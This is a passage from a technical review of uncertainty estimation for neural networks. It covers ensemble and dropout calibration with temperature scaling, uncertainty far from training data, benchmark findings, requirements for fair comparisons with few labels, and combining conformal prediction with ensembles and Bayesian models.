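In the example, this gives 0 − 0.058. Any disagreement between calibrated networks therefore makes their average underconfident. The same applies to dropout, which also averages forecasts. For dropout networks trained with mixup on all of CIFAR-100, averaging raised the calibration error from 4.9% to 9.1%.

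Temperature scaling should therefore come after averaging the networks' predictions. When Rahaman and Thiery scaled each CIFAR-100 network first, the networks had an average calibration error of 2.1%, but the ensemble's error was 13.2%. Averaging first and then scaling gave the ensemble an error of 3.4%.

Newer networks show the same pattern. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of the image classifier ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Combining them in an ensemble raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2%, but it also raised the calibration error from 1% to 3%. Temperature scaling brought the error back to 1%. (The paper prints these errors as 0.01% and 0.03%, but values that small would be below the sampling noise.) When each pixel of a street scene had to be classified, the calibration error was 0.5% for one network, 1.6% for an ensemble of four and 1.5% for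 dropout.

### Uncertainty far from the training data

A method that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs may still fail to flag unusual ones. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six algorithms on artificial data with two features and two overlapping classes. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout and an evidential network. The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, are older statistical methods.

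With 250 to 10,000 training points, all six were reasonably well calibrated on most ordinary test points. But both ensembles and the dropout network had almost zero uncertainty on points several times as far from the centre as most of the training data, however many points they were trained on. The evidential network did no better overall, and its uncertainty on ordinary test points rose as the training set grew, when it should have fallen.

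The disagreement between an ensemble's networks can vanish in a region with no training data. Suppose two networks have log-odds of 0.2r and 0.3r at distance r from the centre. At r = 10 their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95. At r = 100, where there is no training data, both are practically 1.

The two statistical methods did become more uncertain far from the data. A Gaussian process treats nearby inputs as having related answers, so labelled examples have little effect on its predictions for distant inputs. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of labels, which rules it out for large datasets but hardly matters with 300 labels. It also needs a suitable measure of similarity between inputs, which is hard to specify for raw images.

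Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three small datasets. Ensembles do help somewhat on photographs. In Lafage and colleagues' ImageNet test, an image of a very different kind got a higher warning score than a familiar one 92.1% of the time with the ensemble, against 90.8% with one network. Ensembles that use unlabelled data to force their members to disagree, described in the earlier section on unfamiliar inputs, are a more direct remedy.

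### Which estimator suits which task

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all starting from the same pretrained network, and found that none was best at everything.

| Task | Best methods | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Flag blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance | It was tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and lost its lead at the next level |
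| Match the disagreement between human annotators | No clear winner | Nearly all rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46 |
| Rank the model's own errors | Evidential networks | They were less accurate, and lost their lead at equal accuracy |
| Decide which images to leave unanswered | Nearly all alike | Few did better than an ordinary network |
| Give correct probabilities | Laplace and temperature scaling | Both used held-out labels |

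An ordinary network's top probability is therefore often enough to rank errors, and the special methods matter more when the probabilities themselves have to be accurate. The last row is also relevant to the comparison with data-centric methods, because the two best methods in it used labels for calibration and most of the others did not.

Many methods also report separate figures for noise and lack of knowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two figures for every method that produces both, so in practice they measure nearly the same thing. This split is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether more labels would help.

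When the study was repeated on CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods had a correlation below 0.5 with the ImageNet ranking on nine of 13 tasks. Much of the evidence on few labels comes from CIFAR-10, so it may not predict which method is best for a hospital's scans. The ImageNet results don't cover training with few labels, since they come from networks trained on more than a million.

### What a fair comparison requires

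Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reusing labels works better than changing the model. The comparison needs at least these conditions:

1. Both sides get the same total number of labels, including those for tuning, early stopping and calibration.
2. Both start from the same pretrained model.
3. Both get similar computing time. Five-fold CV+ and an ensemble of five each train five networks, for example.
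4. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on many random splits of the data.
5. The results give coverage together with interval width, or calibration error together with accuracy and a proper score.

Published studies often break the first condition. Grefsrud and colleagues trained each neural method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss on 5,000 validation points, so their results for 250 training points depend on 5,250 labels. Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 labels for tuning in their test with 50 training labels. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for tuning, and *SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set aside 10% of each training set. These choices do little harm when labels are plentiful, but someone with 300 labels cannot copy them.

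Giving a calibration set to only one side of the comparison can reverse the ranking. The table uses Rahaman and Thiery's calibration errors for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup.

| Who gets held-out labels for a temperature | One network | Ensemble | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.8% | 5.9% | Ensemble |
| Only the single network | 2.1% | 5.9% | Single network |
| Only the ensemble | 9.8% | 3.4% | Ensemble |
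| Both | 2.1% | 3.4% | Single network |

The ensemble has the better Brier score in all four rows, because it is more accurate. A paper that reported only calibration error could therefore make either method look better by choosing which one gets the extra labels.

The ranking of methods by interval width can reverse in the same way. In the earlier linear regression with 20 predictors and 100 labels, suppose a change to the model makes its typical error 10% smaller at every training size. If additional labels are available for calibration, the improved model can train on all 100, and its intervals are 10% narrower than those of jackknife+ with the plain regression. If half of the 100 labels must be used for calibration instead, the improved model's typical error grows by 16%, and its intervals are 5% wider than those of jackknife+.

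The fourth condition matters because, with 100 calibration labels and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of three percentage points. Averaging over three independent runs, a common number in this field, gives a standard error of 1.7 points, while 50 runs reduce it to 0.4. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) reports averages over 50 random splits. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) trains new ensembles on each of 100 simulated datasets, which makes it possible to measure coverage separately at each input.

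Interval width needs to be reported with coverage because a method can produce narrower intervals just by missing more cases. If errors are normally distributed, an interval with 87% coverage is 8% narrower than one with 90%, even if the predictions are no more accurate.

### Existing direct comparisons

No published study appears to both compare cross-validated or semi-supervised calibration with the five model-centric methods and meet all five conditions. The closest comparisons each cover part of the question.

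In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021), Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman compared Bayesian methods, ensembles, networks that output intervals directly, and conformal prediction. Performance varied greatly across datasets, which they attribute to assumptions that hold for some datasets but not others. Adding a conformal step fixed methods that performed poorly without one. They used only split conformal prediction and no unlabelled data, so the study shows the value of calibration labels but doesn't test the reuse of training labels.

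For unlabelled data, the most informative test is the one by Sharma and colleagues described earlier, in which a pretrained network with a Laplace head did far better than an ensemble of five when labels were few. But the ensemble was not pretrained, and an ensemble built on the same pretrained encoder would be a fairer comparison. The earlier comparison of ACP-GN with the standard Laplace approximation used small regression datasets.

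In *Data-SUITE*, Seedat and colleagues compare "data-centric" and "model-centric" methods, but by these terms they mean building intervals around the input features and around the prediction, respectively. They built both kinds of interval with the same five base methods, then measured a separate regression model's error on the 100 cases with the narrowest intervals. Feature intervals picked out cases with lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. However, the researchers had created the difficult cases by disturbing the features, so the test suited methods that look at features. The test also did not measure how many labels a valid interval needs.

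### Combining the two approaches

Both kinds of method draw on the same limited labels and computing time, but a user can often combine them. Conformal prediction works with any model, including an ensemble. With an ensemble's mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the score is |y − μ(x)|/σ(x). If the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores is 2.4, the calibrated interval is μ(x) ± 2.4σ(x), which is 46% wider than the bell-curve interval of μ(x) ± 1.645σ(x). The calibration labels set the factor of 2.4, which is the same for every house, so the intervals differ in width only because σ(x) does. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the predictive distributions of ensembles and other models for time series.

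Conformal prediction works just as well with Bayesian models. Angelopoulos and Bates use the model's predictive density as the score, so the prediction set contains the answers with the highest density. The coverage guarantee holds even if the Bayesian assumptions are wrong. If they are right, and some technical conditions hold, no other conformal procedure has smaller sets on average. In an experiment on images of skin conditions, *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that a Bayesian network's own prediction sets missed their coverage target and that adding a conformal step corrected this.

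Ensembles are harder to combine with label reuse. For each labelled example, the jackknife+-after-bootstrap needs some networks that did not train on it, but every network in a standard deep ensemble trains on all the examples. The user has to train each network on a bootstrap sample instead, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. With 200 labels, that may make the networks noticeably worse. Ten-fold CV+ trains each network on 90% of the labels, so it is probably the better choice for a model that needs as much data as possible.

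The last-layer Laplace approximation combines easily with unlabelled data because it treats the features as fixed. Those features can come from pretraining on unlabelled inputs, as in Sharma and colleagues' test.

### What to try first

The conformal guarantees in this table are proved, but most of the other recommendations are based on a few experiments, often on CIFAR-10.

| Situation | Try first | Evidence |
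|---|---|---|
| A few hundred labels, numerical answers | Jackknife+ or CV+ around the best available model | Barber and colleagues measured coverage near 90% with 200 training examples, usually with narrower intervals than a split gave |
| A few hundred labels, class probabilities | An ensemble, averaged first and then temperature-scaled on about 50 of the labels | Rahaman and Thiery cut the calibration error from 13.9% to 3.3% within the same 1,000 labels |
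| Few labels and many unlabelled inputs from the same source | A pretrained encoder with a Laplace head | Sharma and colleagues got a 1.7% calibration error from 50 training labels, plus 1,000 for tuning |
| Changed conditions | A small random sample of new labels, with reweighting if the user knows what changed | Tibshirani and colleagues raised coverage from 82% to 91% by reweighting; only new labels reveal a changed relation of label to input |
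| Unfamiliar inputs | A distance score on good features, next to the ordinary probabilities | Grefsrud and colleagues found almost no uncertainty far from the data in ensembles and dropout |
| A guaranteed coverage level | Split conformal prediction around any model, with a raised threshold if one predictor must meet the target | The guarantee is a theorem for exchangeable data; Dewolf and colleagues show that it also repairs poor intervals |
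| Little computing time | Temperature scaling, or last-layer Laplace on an existing network | Mucsányi and colleagues found these two much better calibrated than an ordinary network on ImageNet |
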